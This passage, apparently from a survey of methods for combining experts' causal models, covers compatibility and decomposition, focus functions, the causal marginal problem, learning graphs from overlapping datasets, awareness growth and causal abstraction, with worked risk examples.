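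A partial model can still answer some questions. A statement counts as true if every way of filling in the missing values makes it true, and as undefined if some ways make it true and others make it false. Suppose radicalisation requires unfavourable values of order, boundary and leadership together. Then an intervention that makes leadership favourable prevents radicalisation, whatever the missing values for order are. Leaving some cases undefined is more honest than completing the equation, because neither expert has studied those cases.

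### Splitting a model into parts

The policymaker can also *decompose* each model and merge only the compatible parts. She sorts the model's endogenous variables into ordered groups, so that no variable in a later group is an ancestor of one in an earlier group. Each group becomes a small model, in which causes from outside the group count as exogenous. Merging all the parts of one model gives back the original.

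For the two prisons, Alrajeh and colleagues use four groups, for order, the boundary, leadership and radicalisation itself. The two parts about the boundary are fully compatible. Merging them suggests that in both prisons, rules about prisoners' street clothing, or about how freely religious leaders can hold services, could change the boundary and, through it, the risk of radicalisation. The policymaker can learn this without settling what determines order. Alrajeh and colleagues conjecture that merging compatible parts is an alternative to working with partial models.

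They also describe the inquiry into the death of Peter Connelly, known as Baby P, who died in Britain in 2007 after prolonged abuse. Each expert knew about one part of the system, such as the police, the courts, the medical system or social services. But the policymaker couldn't make each institution a single group, because the groups had to be in causal order. A family visit by social services influenced whether there was a court hearing, and the hearing influenced whether social services put the child on a protection register. The policymaker therefore had to split social services into two groups, with the court between them. Several of these parts also appear in a model of the earlier case of Victoria Climbié, another child killed by abuse. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest that a policymaker should favour reforms to a part that appears in several cases.

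Any model can be split into groups of one variable each, but this achieves nothing. A useful split has few arrows between its groups. Alrajeh and colleagues expect most real models to have a useful split, though they give only a handful of examples.

Smaller parts are also easier to check. To establish that two models are compatible, we may have to compare them under every setting of their shared variables, and 20 two-valued variables have over a million settings. If each equation is given as a full table of inputs and outputs, the check takes time polynomial in the size of the tables, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the equations are given as short formulas, the problem is *co-NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The proof compares a model in which C is given by an arbitrary logical formula with one in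 which C always equals 1. The two models are compatible exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether it is always true is a standard hard problem. With the few variables that experts usually supply, the check should be manageable.

### The reply to the impossibility theorem

Alrajeh and colleagues claim that their method satisfies all but one of the four conditions in the impossibility theorem of Bradley and colleagues. The exception is the part of unbiasedness that requires treating "yes" and "no" alike. When two compatible models have the same variables, an arrow enters the merged graph only if both models contain it. One model's "no" therefore overrides the other's "yes", which Alrajeh and colleagues consider appropriate.

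The claim to satisfy universal domain is harder to accept, since the two famine experts don't get a collective graph. If two models have exactly the same variables, no variable can lie between a shared cause and its effect in one model but be absent from the other. MI1 then requires both models to have the same arrows, and agreement about interventions requires the same equations. So the method helps when people include different variables, but in the setting of the impossibility theorem, where everyone uses the same variables, it merges only models that are already identical.

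For those disagreements, the policymaker can spread her confidence over the possible mergers. Suppose a third famine expert accepts expert 2's graph and adds government corruption as a cause of conflict. Merging these two experts' models just gives the third expert's model. Alrajeh and colleagues suppose that the agency gives experts 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 of being right. They treat these as independent, rule out the combinations in which incompatible experts are both right, and rescale:

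| Who is right | Before rescaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The probability that conflict affects famine directly is the sum of the last three rows, about 0.86. To calculate the chance that an intervention will work, the agency can likewise add up the probabilities of the models in which it does. But the independence assumption is doubtful here. Everything in expert 2's model also follows from expert 3's, so expert 3 can't be right while expert 2 is wrong. Without the row for that case, the probability of a direct effect is 0.82.

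### Recording what each expert considered

A missing arrow can mean that an expert looked for an effect and found none, or that she never looked. The causal models described so far don't record which. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, add a *focus function*, G, to each model. For each variable C, G(C) is the set of variables the expert considered as possible causes of C. It always includes C's parents, and may include variables she considered and rejected. The policymaker could get this information from the expert or from her published experiments.

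M₁ *can explain* M₂ with respect to C if:

- C has the same possible values in both models.
- G₂(C) ⊆ G₁(C), so the first expert considered every possible cause of C that the second did.
- For every setting x of the variables in G₂(C) and every context of M₂, there is a context of M₁ in which do(G₂(C) = x) gives C the same value as it has in M₂.

The third condition requires the first expert's model to allow everything the second expert could have observed about C. Two models are compatible in this sense if, for each shared variable, one model can explain the other. The policymaker then takes each shared variable's equation from the model that can explain the other for that variable.

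In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a scientist wants to know when a chemical reaction occurs. Expert 1 studies the reaction itself, and expert 2 studies how one of the reactants forms. The variables A and B are the amounts of the two reactants, from 1 to 5, and A′ and B′ are the amounts of their sources, from 1 to 3. The temperature T is freezing, cool or hot, and C records whether the reaction occurs. Both experts accept A = A′. Their other equations are:

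| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of B | B = B′ | B = B′ + 2 if freezing; otherwise B = B′ |
| Reaction occurs if | A + B ≥ 9 when freezing, ≥ 5 when cool, ≥ 4 when hot | A + B ≥ 5 |

Expert 1 never considered whether temperature affects B, and expert 2 never considered whether it affects the reaction directly. Expert 1 can explain expert 2 on the reaction, because her equation matches his whenever it is cool. Expert 2 can explain expert 1 on B, because his equation matches hers whenever it isn't freezing. The merged model therefore uses expert 1's equation for the reaction and expert 2's for B. The models would be incompatible under the method of Alrajeh and colleagues, because both contain temperature and only one has an arrow from it to the reaction.

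There are nine combinations of A′ and B′. The reaction occurs in the following number of them:

| Temperature | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cool | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hot | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Unless somebody intervenes, the merged model gives the same results as expert 1's model. But suppose it is freezing, B′ = 3, and the scientist raises A to 4. In the merged model, B is 5 by expert 2's equation, so A + B reaches 9 and the reaction occurs. In expert 1's model, B would be only 3, and the reaction wouldn't occur even if the scientist raised A to its maximum of 5. In expert 2's model, the reaction would have occurred without the extra A. Only the merged model implies that the reaction occurs because the scientist raised A.

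The merged model also contradicts much of what expert 2 would have predicted about freezing conditions. Alrajeh and colleagues' method preserves each expert's conclusions at the default settings, whatever values the shared variables take. Friedenberg and Halpern give up this guarantee so that they can merge more models. For example, they could merge the famine experts' models if expert 1 had never considered a direct effect of conflict on famine, expert 2 had never considered its effect on yields, and their equations were compatible. In the merged model, conflict would then cause famine both directly and through its effect on yields.

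This kind of merger can also fail. Suppose one expert has arrows from A to B and from C to D, and another has arrows from B to C and from D to A. If neither considered any other causes, the merged graph is a loop. Friedenberg and Halpern give a quick test. If a graph containing all the arrows from both models has no loop, the merged model won't have one either.

In other cases, the merged model is acyclic but can't explain one of the models that went into it. For example, one expert might think that C is true if and only if exactly one of A and B is true. A second expert thinks that A and B both always equal D, and treats C as exogenous, so that it can be true or false. In the merged model, A and B are always equal, so C can never be true unless someone intervenes. Friedenberg and Halpern leave the merger undefined in such cases and recommend more experiments. They prove that when the merged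 model can explain both originals, it is the simplest model that can, meaning that any other model that can explain both can also explain the merged one.

### When to trust the expert who considered more

The case for preferring expert 1's account of the reaction is that she has evidence about temperature and expert 2 has none. He left temperature out because he was fairly sure it didn't matter, but her model shows how he could have been wrong without any experimental error. If his laboratory was always cool, he would have seen exactly what he reported.

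But the definition requires only that some context would produce each observation, and the context can differ from one observation to the next. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of an expert who considers four possible causes of C (A₁, A₂, A₃ and D) and concludes that C = D. A colleague who considered only the first three concludes that C = A₁ + A₂ + A₃. Under the definition, the first expert can explain the second, but only if D happened to equal A₁ + A₂ + A₃ every time the colleague ran an experiment. It is much more reasonable to conclude that one of them is wrong.

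Friedenberg and Halpern therefore count how many contexts an explanation needs, and suggest that the policymaker either reject mergers that need too many or give them less weight. In one of their examples, a merger that needs four contexts gets a probability of 0.28 if its weight is divided by the number of contexts, and less than 0.1 if its weight falls exponentially with that number. They leave the choice of penalty to the policymaker. They also suggest considering how likely the required contexts are, which seems more important, because an explanation that needs only one context is poor if that context hardly ever occurs, and one that needs several may be good if conditions vary a lot.

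It is often possible to ask experts about the conditions they worked in. In the chemistry example, the scientist could ask expert 2 how cold his laboratory was. The answer might count against the merger, because expert 2 did consider temperature when he studied how B forms. If he ran those experiments in freezing conditions and saw the reaction occur with A = 3 and B = 5, expert 1's threshold of 9 must be wrong. The definition doesn't take this evidence into account, because temperature isn't in expert 2's focus set for the reaction.

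The scientist should also ask how each expert considered a variable. An expert who varied the temperature deserves more trust than one who only thought about it, but both can list it in their focus sets. An expert who tests many factors also has more chances to mistake a coincidence for an effect. If two experts considered the same possible causes but have different equations, neither can explain the other, so the focus function can't settle their dispute.

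### Shared variables need the same values

Both methods start from a list of the variables that the models share, which someone must draw up correctly. Alrajeh and colleagues explicitly assume that experts who use the same variable are referring to the same phenomenon. If two doctors mean different things by "cholesterol" but both record it as low or high, the conditions do not reveal the difference.

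Both methods also require a shared variable to have the same set of values in each model. This rules out Ben and Carla's case in the running example, even though they have nothing to disagree about, because his variable has three values and hers has two. If they count these as one shared variable, its values don't match and neither method applies. If they count them as two variables, each model appears to lack a factor that the other includes, although Ben's model already contains everything in Carla's.

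Ana and Ben would run into a further problem if they counted the total T and the difference G as separate causes of D. Each considered a cause that the other didn't, so their models are neither fully compatible nor able to explain each other. The models could still be partially compatible with respect to D if state 00 were the default, since both models have a risk of D of 0.2 there. In the resulting partial model, D would depend on both T and G, and the entry for do(T = 2, G = 1) would be blank, just like the entry for a combination that nobody had studied. But no study could fill it in, because nobody can carry out that intervention.

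## Building a common refinement when values differ

Ana and Ben can restate both models in terms of the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11, the cells of their common refinement, instead of treating the total and the difference as separate causes. Two partitions of the same set always have a common refinement. But to act on it, a person needs to know the risk of D in each cell, which the two models may not determine.

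### Coarse claims as averages

Ana puts the risk of D at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 for totals of 0, 1 and 2. The intervention do(T = 1) is ambiguous because raising H leads to state 01, where the risk is 0.1, while raising L leads to state 10, where the risk is 0.4. We therefore need to know how Ana got 0.25 to tell what it implies about these two states.

Suppose each coarse risk is an average of the fine risks in its cell, weighted by how common each state currently is. States 01 and 10 are equally common, so the coarse risk for their cell is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25. This assumption is reasonable if Ana observed people as they were and nothing else influenced both their state and their outcome, or if she ran a trial that reproduced the existing proportions. The assumption fails if her trial only raised H.

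Ben's averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for differences of −1, 0 and 1. Ana's cells T = 0 and T = 2 contain one state each, so the risk is 0.2 in both state 00 and state 11. Ben's cells G = −1 and G = 1 also contain one state each, so the risk is 0.1 in state 01 and 0.4 in state 10. Together they have the risk in all four states, which neither could have worked out alone.

Two of their six figures are left over and provide a check. Ana's 0.25 has to equal the average for states 01 and 10, and Ben's 0.2 has to equal the average for states 00 and 11. Both do. If Ana's trial had only raised H, she would have reported 0.1 for T = 1, and the mismatch would have shown that something was wrong.

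Now suppose that Lena records only L and Hugo records only H. Lena finds a risk of 0.15 when L = 0 and 0.3 when L = 1. Hugo finds 0.3 when H = 0 and 0.15 when H = 1. Many sets of fine risks fit these four averages:

| State (LH) | Risk of D | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2 + t | 0 | 0.3 |
| 01 | 0.1 − t | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 − t | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.2 + t | 0 | 0.3 |

The number t can be anything from −0.2 to 0.1, since outside that range some risk would be negative. The true value is 0, but Lena and Hugo can't know this. Suppose a doctor wants to lower L in a patient in state 10, which would move her to state 00. If t = −0.2, the treatment lowers her risk from 0.6 to 0. If t = 0.1, it leaves her risk at 0.3.

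The risks would be even more uncertain if Lena and Hugo didn't know that the four states are equally common. She knows that L = 1 for half the population and he knows that H = 1 for half, but their records don't show how often both are true. If any overlap is possible, the risk in state 10 could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 1. Ana and Ben, by contrast, know how common each state is, because every state has a cell to itself in one of their partitions.

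### When averages are enough

We can tell the two cases apart with a graph that has a dot for each cell of each person's partition and a link between two dots if their cells share a state. Each link stands for one cell of the common refinement. The averages alone determine every fine risk if and only if the graph has no cycle, which is a route that returns to its starting dot without using a link twice.

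Ana and Ben's graph consists of two separate chains:

- T = 0, linked to G = 0, linked to T = 2
- G = −1, linked to T = 1, linked to G = 1

Lena and Hugo's graph is a ring that runs from L = 0 to H = 0 to L = 1 to H = 1 and back to L = 0.

The rule holds because a graph with links but no cycle always has a dot with exactly one link. The cell at that dot overlaps only one of the other person's cells, so its average is a fine risk. We can subtract this risk's contribution from the average at the other end of the link, delete the link, and repeat until no links are left.

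If there is a cycle, we can change the fine risks without changing any average. A link's contribution is its risk multiplied by its probability. We can go round the cycle, alternately adding a small amount to one link's contribution and subtracting the same amount from the next. The cycle alternates between the two people's cells, so it has an even number of links, and the additions and subtractions cancel in each cell. When the states are equally common, this produces the +t and −t in the table.

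The rule uses only the averages, but the fact that a risk must lie between 0 and 1 sometimes provides more information. If Hugo had found no cases of D when H = 1, the risk would have to be 0 in states 01 and 11, and Lena's averages would then determine the risks in the other two states despite the cycle.

The number of risks that remain free is the number of links minus the number of dots plus the number of separate pieces in the graph. This gives 4 − 6 + 2 = 0 for Ana and Ben, and 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 for Lena and Hugo. If two people each use a ten-valued variable and every combination occurs, 81 of the 100 fine risks remain free.

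The graph doesn't depend on the outcome, so Ana and Ben can also work out the fine risks of E. Ben alone would find a risk of 0.3 at every value of G and might conclude that L and H don't matter for E, although the risk of E ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

A third person can supply the missing information. Carla's risk for the case where L exceeds H is 0.4, and only state 10 belongs to that cell, so t must be 0. With three or more people, we have to count the independent equations, because a graph that links cells in pairs is no longer enough. Lena could also find t from a second population with a different mix of states. Suppose she is told that in another town only a quarter of the people with L = 1 have H = 1, and she finds that the overall risk among people with L = 1 there is 0.35. The risks must then be 0.4 for state 10 and 0.2 for state 11, because only those values average 0.3 when the two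 states are equally common and 0.35 when state 10 is three times as common as state 11. This works only if each state carries the same risk in both towns.

### The causal marginal problem

Statisticians have long studied the *marginal problem*, which asks whether any joint distribution fits a given set of distributions over overlapping variables, and whether only one does. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to causal models. The paper's simplest case, which resembles Lena and Hugo's, has two independent binary causes of a binary outcome. Researchers have studied each cause with the outcome but never both causes together.

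Gresele and colleagues are mainly interested in what would have happened to a particular person. For example, Alice takes a treatment and wonders what her chances of recovery would have been without it. We can divide patients into four types, according to whether they would recover with the treatment and whether they would without it. A trial can measure the proportion of patients who recover in each group, but not how common each type is, because it can't observe the same person both with and without treatment. The four types therefore form the same kind of ring as Lena and Hugo's four states, and Gresele and colleagues find one free number. Raising it makes two of the types more common and the other two less common.

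A study of another cause can narrow the range. In one version of the worked example, half the patients recover if treated, and half recover if untreated. The treatment might make no difference to anyone, or it might cure half the patients and harm the other half. A second study finds that nobody recovers without a certain gene, which 60 per cent of patients have. At least 40 per cent of patients would therefore fail to recover with or without treatment. Because the recovery rate is 50 per cent in both cases, the proportion who would recover either way must equal the proportion who would fail to recover either way, so it is also at least 40 per cent. The treatment can therefore change the outcome for at most 20 per cent of patients.

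Gresele and colleagues simulated 1,000 random cases in each of two settings. Requiring the two models to fit together reduced the range of possible models in at least 30 per cent of cases, sometimes by more than half, but it often had little or no effect. They also proved that this requirement can never rule out the models in which a cause changes the fewest individual outcomes.

They identify one case in which separate studies contain as much information as a joint one. In this case, there are no hidden common causes, and for every variable, some study has measured it together with all its direct causes. These conditions hold for the chain from crowding to tension to violence, but not for two causes of the same outcome, such as L and H, which both cause D.

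When the data determine only a range, a policymaker can get a single number by adding an assumption. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) assumes that the effects of different causes add up. It also presents two models that give the same observational data and the same results for every intervention on a single variable, so even experiments that change one cause at a time may fail to tell models apart. For Lena and Hugo, additivity means raising L changes the risk by the same amount whatever H is, which gives t = 0.025 and a risk of 0.375 in state 10.

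*Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probabilities closest to uniform among those that fit the data. For Lena and Hugo, it gives a risk of about 0.394 in state 10. Both methods come close to the true risk of 0.4, but they would have given the same answers if the true risk had been 0.3 or 0.6, because Lena's and Hugo's averages would have been the same. In tests on simulated data, maximum entropy produced errors of around 5 per cent. Garrido Mejia and colleagues accept that this success doesn't show that the data determine the joint effects.

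They argue that when there are just two binary causes, the data determine the four risks because there are also four averages. Lena and Hugo's figures are a counterexample. Lena's two averages and Hugo's two must yield the same overall risk, 0.225, so only three of the four equations are independent.

All this work assumes that a shared variable has the same values in each model. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, drop that assumption in what they call the *multi-resolution* marginal problem. In their example, one group of ecologists models human hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another models squirrels, wolves, eagles, red deer and fallow deer. Schooltink and Zennaro add the two kinds of deer together, and the wolves and eagles together, so that both models map into a single coarser one, rather than refining the first model.

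In a simulation with 2,000 records from the first model and 4,000 from the second, they estimated how the numbers of deer and squirrels vary together. They measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The error was 0.34 with the first dataset alone, 0.77 with the second alone and 0.22 with both. But they show that the coarser model may not be unique, even if it agrees with both originals. They conjecture that it is unique if at least one of the originals constrains each arrow and each hidden common cause.

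### Learning the arrows from overlapping datasets

Lena and Hugo at least know that L and H both affect D. Researchers who have only datasets with overlapping variables may also have to work out the arrows. *Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables*, by Tillman, Danks and Glymour, gives the example of economic models of the United States and the United Kingdom, which share only some variables because the two countries record different things. The paper's algorithm, Integration of Overlapping Networks (ION), returns every graph over the full list of variables that is consistent with the separate datasets.

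ION takes as input a graph for each dataset, showing which arrows the data support and which remain uncertain. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a graph that links every pair of variables.
2. Remove each link that an input graph rules out, and copy over any arrowheads that the input graphs establish.
3. Suppose a dataset shows that two variables are independent once we know some others. Find every minimal set of changes that blocks all the routes by which the two could still be dependent.
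4. Try deleting further links, and keep every graph that contradicts none of the inputs.

Tillman and colleagues prove that, given correct inputs, the list contains every graph consistent with them and no others. They tested the algorithm on 100 random four-variable graphs, splitting the variables between two datasets. It made only slightly more errors than standard methods given all four variables in one dataset. They also tried joining the datasets and filling in the missing values with a statistical model, but this linked nearly every pair of variables, even with large samples. They warn that filled-in values can reveal how two variables never measured together are related only if the model already represents that relationship correctly.

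They also divided a real dataset on IQ, brain anatomy, sex and genotype into two overlapping parts. ION recovered a single graph, the same one a standard method found from the complete data. Usually, however, ION returns more than one graph. Dhir and Lee (2019), in *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery*, note that the list can be quite large, and shorten it with methods that infer the direction of an arrow from finer features of the data.

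Other papers add different kinds of information. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) combines experiments with observations, but notes that much can remain undetermined if there are few experiments. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) uses knowledge about the order of the variables. The famine agency could similarly avoid loops by agreeing on the order of events.

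ION handles conflicting input graphs poorly. If X causes Y in one and Y causes X in another, it ignores the conflict, which makes the list of graphs longer and sometimes leaves no graph. It also doesn't help with Lena and Hugo's problem, because a graph with arrows from L and H to D is consistent with every value of t.

### Beliefs about distinctions never drawn before

A policymaker might ask Ana for the risk in state 10. Ana has never distinguished it from state 01, so she might answer 0.25 for both. Averaging her answers with Ben's would give 0.325 for state 10 and 0.175 for state 01. Ignoring Ana on this question would be better, since Ben already has the correct figures of 0.4 and 0.1. Ana knows something only about the average of the two states, but the policymaker can't tell that from her answer of 0.25 for each.

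Philosophers and economists call it *awareness growth* when a person comes to consider possibilities or distinctions that she had never thought of. The best-known rule for it is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, describe it, a person who becomes aware of new actions or consequences should preserve the relative likelihoods of the events she already considered. If P is her old probability and P⁺ her new one, then for any two old events A and B:

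P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Ana's probabilities for totals of 0, 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1. When she learns to distinguish state 01 from state 10, she should keep this ratio, so the two states together have probability 1/2. The rule doesn't determine how to divide this probability between them. Chakravarty and colleagues propose an additional assumption that narrows the options. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends the original theory to cases where a discovery leads a person to rule out states she previously thought possible.

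The rule can go wrong when a new possibility falls under an old description. Suppose a doctor has heard of viruses but not of bacteria. She gives a probability of 0.5 to an allergy and 0.5 to a virus, and therefore 0.5 to an infection. Then she learns that bacteria exist. If she has to keep the ratio of "infection" to "virus" at 1 : 1, she must give a bacterial infection a probability of zero. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. She thinks we also have to consider people's dispositions towards propositions they are not yet aware of. For example, the doctor may already have been disposed to count a bacterial illness as an infection.

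Problems can arise even when a person only splits old cells. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the usual Bayesian advice to leave unaffected beliefs alone extends to growing awareness. Suppose Ana learns that her total is the sum of L and H, and remembers that most of her patients take a drug that lowers L. She always knew about the drug but never saw its relevance. Now it gives her a reason to lower the probability of a total of 2 relative to a total of 0. The ratio between the probabilities of two old events should therefore change, although she has only drawn a finer distinction. A defender of the advice could answer that the change comes from old evidence about the drug, and that the advice covers only the new distinction. But when a new distinction makes old evidence relevant, it may be hard to separate their effects.

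Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani that a person first revises what she is aware of, and only then extends her beliefs. The doctor would first have to settle whether her old term "infection" corresponds to "virus" or to "virus or bacterium" in her new vocabulary, and could then ask which ratios to preserve. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment, because awareness growth always happens by refinement, in which a person learns to discern more. This fits a common refinement well, since on her view a new possibility is always part of an old cell.

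These disputes matter most when experts can't agree on what the possible states are, but Ana and Ben accept the same four. Once Ana understands the distinction, she can keep her own probabilities for the totals and adopt Ben's split of the probability between states 01 and 10, since he has evidence about it. If nobody had such evidence, reverse Bayesianism wouldn't provide it.

### How refinement grows

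The number of cells can multiply with each person who joins. If ten people each use a three-valued variable and every combination occurs, the common refinement has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. The ten people's averages provide at most 21 independent equations, so almost all the fine risks remain free. A trial that measured these risks directly, with 100 patients in each cell, would need nearly six million patients.

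Questions about individuals are even harder, because with m binary causes of a binary outcome, a person's outcome could depend on the causes in 2^(2^m) ways. Gresele and colleagues list all 16 for two causes. Three causes give 256, and five give more than four billion.

Real cases needn't be this bad, because many combinations may be impossible and some people's variables add nothing new. Ana and Ben need only four cells, and Carla could join them without adding a fifth.

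## Causal abstraction maps as a test of alignment

Ana's and Ben's variables cross-cut, but both are functions of the four states, so we can compare each person's model with the four-state model. A *causal abstraction* is a map from a fine model to a coarse one under which the coarse model correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Ben can rely on his model without knowing the finer details if it passes this test. If it doesn't, we can see which intervention's effects it predicts incorrectly.

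### Intervening and coarsening in either order

The map consists of τ, which takes each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model, and ω, which takes each fine intervention to a coarse one. For Ben, τ takes state 10 to G = 1, and ω takes do(L = 1, H = 0) to do(G = 1). Neither part changes the outcome D.

There are then two routes from a fine intervention to a coarse result. We can work out the effects in the fine model and then coarsen them, or coarsen the intervention first and work out its effects in the coarse model:

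```
coarse intervention ---- coarse model ----> coarse result
        ^                                        ^
        | ω                                      | τ
        |                                        |
fine intervention ------ fine model ------> fine result
```

*Interventional consistency* is the condition that both routes always lead to the same result. Mathematicians say that the square *commutes*. Here is the test for D, using the averages that Ana and Ben reported:

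| State set by the intervention | Risk of D in the fine model | Ben's intervention and risk | Ana's intervention and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2 | do(G = 0): 0.2 | do(T = 0): 0.2 |
| 01 | 0.1 | do(G = −1): 0.1 | do(T = 1): 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.4 | do(G = 1): 0.4 | do(T = 1): 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.2 | do(G = 0): 0.2 | do(T = 2): 0.2 |

Ben's model passes, because the two states he doesn't distinguish, 00 and 11, have the same risk. Ana's model fails in both rows where T = 1. She can't fix it by changing her figure of 0.25, since no single number equals both 0.1 and 0.4. Her model is still right about untreated people, because a quarter of those with a total of 1 develop D. It would therefore have passed a test that used only observations.

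For the other outcome, E, the results are reversed. States 01 and 10 both have a risk of 0.3, so Ana's total passes. Ben's difference fails, because do(G = 0) can produce a risk of 0.1 or 0.5.

### Ambiguous interventions

An intervention on a coarse variable is *ambiguous* if several fine states with different effects can realise it. The intervention do(T = 1) is ambiguous for D in the same way as setting total cholesterol to "medium" in Spirtes and Scheines's example. Ben's do(G = 0) can also produce two states, but it is ambiguous only for E.

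*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes how this problem confused research on heart disease. Researchers assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower their total cholesterol. Higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. These results needn't conflict if some diets raised LDL and others raised HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that interventions are ambiguous when the map between models fails the consistency test.

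People often know something about how an intervention will happen. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that somebody could in theory bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this. The paper represents such knowledge with an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each fine intervention given a coarse one.

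Suppose Ana's clinic treats patients in state 00 and sets their total to 1 by raising L in a proportion p of cases and H in the others. The risk of D under do(T = 1) is then 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.3p. Ana's figure of 0.25 is right if p is 0.5. In a clinic where p is 0.9, the risk is 0.37. A trial at one clinic can therefore give the wrong risk for another, even if both clinics report the total accurately and their patients are alike.

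Xia and Bareinboim's *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) extends the theory to maps like Ana's, which take fine interventions with different effects to the same coarse intervention. This lets us reason with a variable that fails the exact test. But any single risk for do(T = 1) depends on the weights given to states 01 and 10, so Ana should report those weights along with the risk.

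### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Several definitions make the commuting square precise. They differ in which interventions they test and in how freely we can choose the maps.

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the first, *exact transformation*. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions, which can leave out any that are impossible or of no interest. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed fine intervention i and every coarse state k:

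P(k under ω(i)) in the coarse model = P(τ(s) = k under i) in the fine model

Here s is the state that results from i. Every allowed coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention. The map ω must also preserve order, so if j consists of i and some further changes, then ω(j) must consist of ω(i) and perhaps some further changes. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example without this rule in which all the probabilities match, but leaving the fine system alone corresponds to an intervention in the coarse model.

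They also prove that averages can pass the test. Suppose n variables affect m others linearly, and each of the n has the same total effect, a, on the m. Then the average of the m variables equals na/m times the average of the n, plus noise. Raising the average of the n by a given amount has the same effect on the average of the m, whichever of the n variables somebody raises. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition, because their effects on heart disease have opposite signs.

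The result of the test depends on which interventions are allowed. If the only treatment that could produce T = 1 raised L, then do(T = 1) would always lead to state 10, and Ana could correctly use a risk of 0.4. She would also have to add a hidden common cause of T and D to explain why only a quarter of untreated people with T = 1 develop D.

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformation is too permissive. Any two unrelated models, such as one of a lawn and one of a prison, are exact transformations of each other if each has a single possible context and allows no interventions. In each direction, τ can take every state of one model to the only state that occurs in the other.

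Their first repair is *uniform transformation*, which requires that, for any probabilities over the fine model's contexts, some probabilities over the coarse model's contexts make the transformation exact. They prove this is equivalent to having a third map, from fine contexts to coarse contexts, that makes the square commute in every context. The lawn and the prison no longer pass, because a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide the differences between them.

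Uniform transformation still allows an arbitrary map ω between interventions. Suppose that in one model, a first lamp switches on a second, and in another model, the two lamps have separate switches. We allow only interventions on the first lamp in the first model, and only interventions that turn both lamps on or both off in the second. If ω matches these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first model has one lamp affecting the other.

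To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern make τ determine ω. ω maps a fine intervention to a coarse one if coarsening all the fine states possible after the first gives exactly the set of states possible after the second. If no coarse intervention meets this condition, the fine intervention has no counterpart. In their voting example, setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting the group's total. Setting one voter's vote to "yes" only rules out a total of 0, so it corresponds to no intervention on the total. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which treats probabilities under intervention as basic instead of deriving them from equations, also uses no separate map for interventions.

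Another loophole is that the coarse model can include states that correspond to nothing in the fine one. Somebody could add a switch that τ always leaves on, then write any equations for what happens when it is off. Beckers and Halpern therefore require every coarse state to correspond to some fine state. A map that meets both requirements, with a suitable map between contexts, is an *abstraction*.

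An abstraction can still rely on a short list of allowed interventions. *Strong abstraction* instead requires testing every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, and these counterparts must include every possible intervention on the coarse variables. Beckers and Halpern give a counterexample with a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels, where the coarse variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the numbers can't differ by more than 2,500. We can set both numbers together, but we can't set one and leave the other free to take any value, so the pair is an abstraction but not a strong one. The same is true of T and G as a pair, if we count only their four possible combinations as coarse states.

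Strong abstraction can be too strict. Beckers and Halpern give an example that reduces an object's velocity, height and mass to its kinetic and potential energy. After an intervention on mass alone, each energy can still take any value, depending on the velocity and height, so ω maps the intervention to doing nothing. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy, so the square doesn't commute. The two energies are still a useful abstraction if we don't allow interventions on mass alone.

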